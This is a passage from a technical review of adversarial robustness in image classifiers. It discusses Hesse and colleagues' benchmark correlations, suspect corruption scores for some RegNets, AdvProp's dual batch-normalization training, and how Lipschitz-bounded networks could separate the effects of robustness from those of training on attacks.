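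| Calibration error | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Class balance | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Object focus | 0.45 | < 0.01 |
| Shape bias | 0.17 | < 0.01 |

Clean accuracy rises with robustness across the pool of models, yet adversarial training lowered it in all eleven matched pairs. Both results can be correct. Newer and larger networks tend to be more accurate and also slightly more robust, which produces a positive correlation even though making any one of them truly robust lowers its accuracy. Hesse and colleagues treat the correlation as evidence against the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues proposed. The matched pairs are a much better test of that trade-off, and they support it.

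An earlier study found that networks with more local robustness also performed better on corrupted inputs and unfamiliar domains. Hesse and colleagues reproduced this with a similar set of models, where local robustness had a correlation of 0.65 with corruption robustness and 0.69 with out-of-domain robustness. Neither correlation was significant in their full pool of models.

The smaller pool ranges from old VGG networks to recent transformers, some pretrained on extra data. VGG-16 scores 0.02 on adversarial robustness and 0.43 on out-of-domain robustness, while a large vision transformer pretrained on the bigger version of ImageNet scores 0.24 and 0.77. Neither had adversarial training, so the correlation may mostly reflect progress in architectures and data.

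The A1, A2 and A3 networks help explain why the correlation vanishes in the full pool. These 57 networks score high on adversarial robustness but very low on the other two measures. The A1 networks average 0.06 for corruption robustness and 0.31 for out-of-domain robustness, compared with 0.50 and 0.52 for standard versions. They are all convolutional networks trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, the only group of convolutional networks in the pool for which Hesse and colleagues found a negative correlation between adversarial robustness and the other two measures. For transformers, the correlations were positive.

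The corruption scores of these networks may themselves be wrong. A score of 0.06 means that a network with 80% clean accuracy labels only about 5% of corrupted images correctly. Hesse and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but a few standard networks show the same collapse while close relatives do not:

| Standard RegNet | Clean accuracy | Adversarial robustness | Corruption robustness | Out-of-domain robustness |
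|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet-Y 3.2GF | 0.79 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| RegNet-Y 4GF | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| RegNet-Y 8GF | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The middle network is only slightly larger than the first, so size can't explain the difference. The middle network might have been trained differently, or the test might have prepared images incorrectly for it, for example by misscaling the pixel values. Rerunning the corruption test with each network's own image settings would show which explanation is right.

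Replacing FGSM and PGD with AutoAttack did not change any of the statistically significant conclusions from the correlations. This offers limited reassurance, because the ranking under AutoAttack still depends mostly on small differences between networks that fail on almost every attacked image. Removing the adversarially trained networks would barely change a rank correlation across more than 300 models, even though the effects of substantial robustness can be observed only in those networks.

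Adding more models makes a correlation more precise, but it doesn't remove the influence of size, data or training recipe.

### Robustness or the training method?

Even comparing matched pairs of models can't separate the effects of robustness from the other effects of adversarial training, which also takes more computation and often uses different data augmentation and regularization settings. AdvProp helps separate these effects because it uses adversarial examples to improve ordinary accuracy instead of robustness.

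Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) introduced AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*. They argue that adversarial examples can act as extra training data that prevents overfitting, provided the network processes them separately from clean images. Mixing the two causes a problem in batch normalization, which rescales each layer's activations using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If a unit's activations average 0 for clean images and 1 for adversarial ones, an evenly mixed batch has a mean of 0.5, which is wrong for both.

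AdvProp therefore gives each of these layers two sets of statistics. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) describes the procedure. For each batch of clean images, AdvProp creates adversarial versions by attacking the network through a second, auxiliary set of normalization layers. It then trains on both kinds of image, passing clean images through the original set and adversarial ones through the auxiliary set. All other weights are shared. Once trained, the network uses only the original normalization layers, as *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) explains.

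On EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, AdvProp improved results on four tests:

| Test | Improvement with AdvProp |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-C (corruptions) | 6.5% |
| ImageNet-A (photos chosen because classifiers get them wrong) | 7.0% |
| Stylized-ImageNet (photos with altered textures) | 4.8% |

An even larger network, EfficientNet-B8, reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet without extra data. Larger networks gained more, perhaps because they overfit more easily or have more capacity to learn from both kinds of image.

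These results are almost the opposite of those for the eleven robust networks, which lost accuracy on both clean and corrupted images. Training on adversarial examples can't have caused those losses, since AdvProp does it too. The more likely cause is the requirement that the network used in practice resist the attacks. AdvProp requires only that the shared weights be useful for adversarial images when combined with the auxiliary layers.

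AdvProp's gains might still come partly from a little extra robustness in the final network. Xie and colleagues aimed to improve recognition. Measuring the final network's accuracy under AutoAttack at several small budgets would show how robust it is. Heinrich and colleagues' bird-sound networks are a similar case, since they improved with almost no robustness at the training budget.

Extra computation could also explain AdvProp's gains. With a five-step attack, each batch needs five passes to create the adversarial images and two to train on the clean and adversarial versions, instead of the usual single pass. *Fast AdvProp* reports that performance fell severely when AdvProp was limited to 15 epochs to stay within the ordinary training budget. AdvProp therefore needs to be compared with standard training that runs equally long, and with a version that replaces the attacks with random noise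 but keeps the two sets of normalization layers.

Looking at methods that separate attacks from robustness gives different answers for different benefits:

| Method | Trains on attacks? | Robust in use? | Side benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvProp | Yes | Not its aim | Better accuracy on clean and corrupted images |
| Adversarial training on bird sounds | Yes | Barely | Better accuracy on unfamiliar recordings |
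| Randomized smoothing | No | Yes | Readable gradients |
| Training on randomized textures | No | Not its aim | Strong shape bias |
| Image-text pretraining | No | No | Higher shape bias, better out-of-domain accuracy |

The evidence that robustness causes a benefit is strongest for readable gradients, because they also appear in networks that become robust without being trained on attacks. Shape bias doesn't require robustness. In Hesse and colleagues' study, image-text models had an AutoAttack score of only 0.01, but their average shape bias was 0.56, compared with 0.35 for standard networks of similar architecture. Robustness may still be one of several ways to increase shape bias.

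### What Lipschitz-bounded networks could add

The main studies of calibration, corruptions, transfer and shape bias used adversarial training, so their results can't separate the effects of robustness from those of training on attacks. Lipschitz-bounded networks and certified training would allow a cleaner test, because both can make a network robust without training it on attacks.

A Lipschitz-bounded network should prefer shape to fine texture, because the bound limits how much a small change to an image can change the network's scores. Suppose two classes differ in both shape and texture, and that swapping the shape changes an image by a Euclidean length of 10, while swapping the texture changes it by 0.5. If the difference between the two class scores has a slope of at most 1, swapping the texture can change that difference by at most 0.5, while swapping the shape can change it by up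 to 10. If training requires a large gap between the scores, the network will have to use shape. If shape bias didn't rise in Lipschitz-bounded networks, something else about adversarial training would have to explain why it rose in all eleven pairs.

The prediction for unfamiliar data is less certain. If smoothness is what helps with moderate corruptions, a Lipschitz-bounded network should keep at least as large a share of its accuracy as an adversarially trained one. But a network can't learn from a bound on its slope which features remain useful in fog or in a painting.

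The bound also does not determine calibration, because rescaling all the scores changes a network's confidence but not its robustness. Any calibration benefit would therefore depend on how training sets the scale of the scores.

Low clean accuracy used to make these comparisons difficult, but Hu and colleagues have trained billion-parameter Lipschitz-bounded networks on ImageNet, which may allow a fairer test. Researchers could compare these networks with standard and adversarially trained ones of similar clean accuracy on Hesse and colleagues' benchmark, which accepts any ImageNet classifier without further training. They could measure robustness with AutoAttack.
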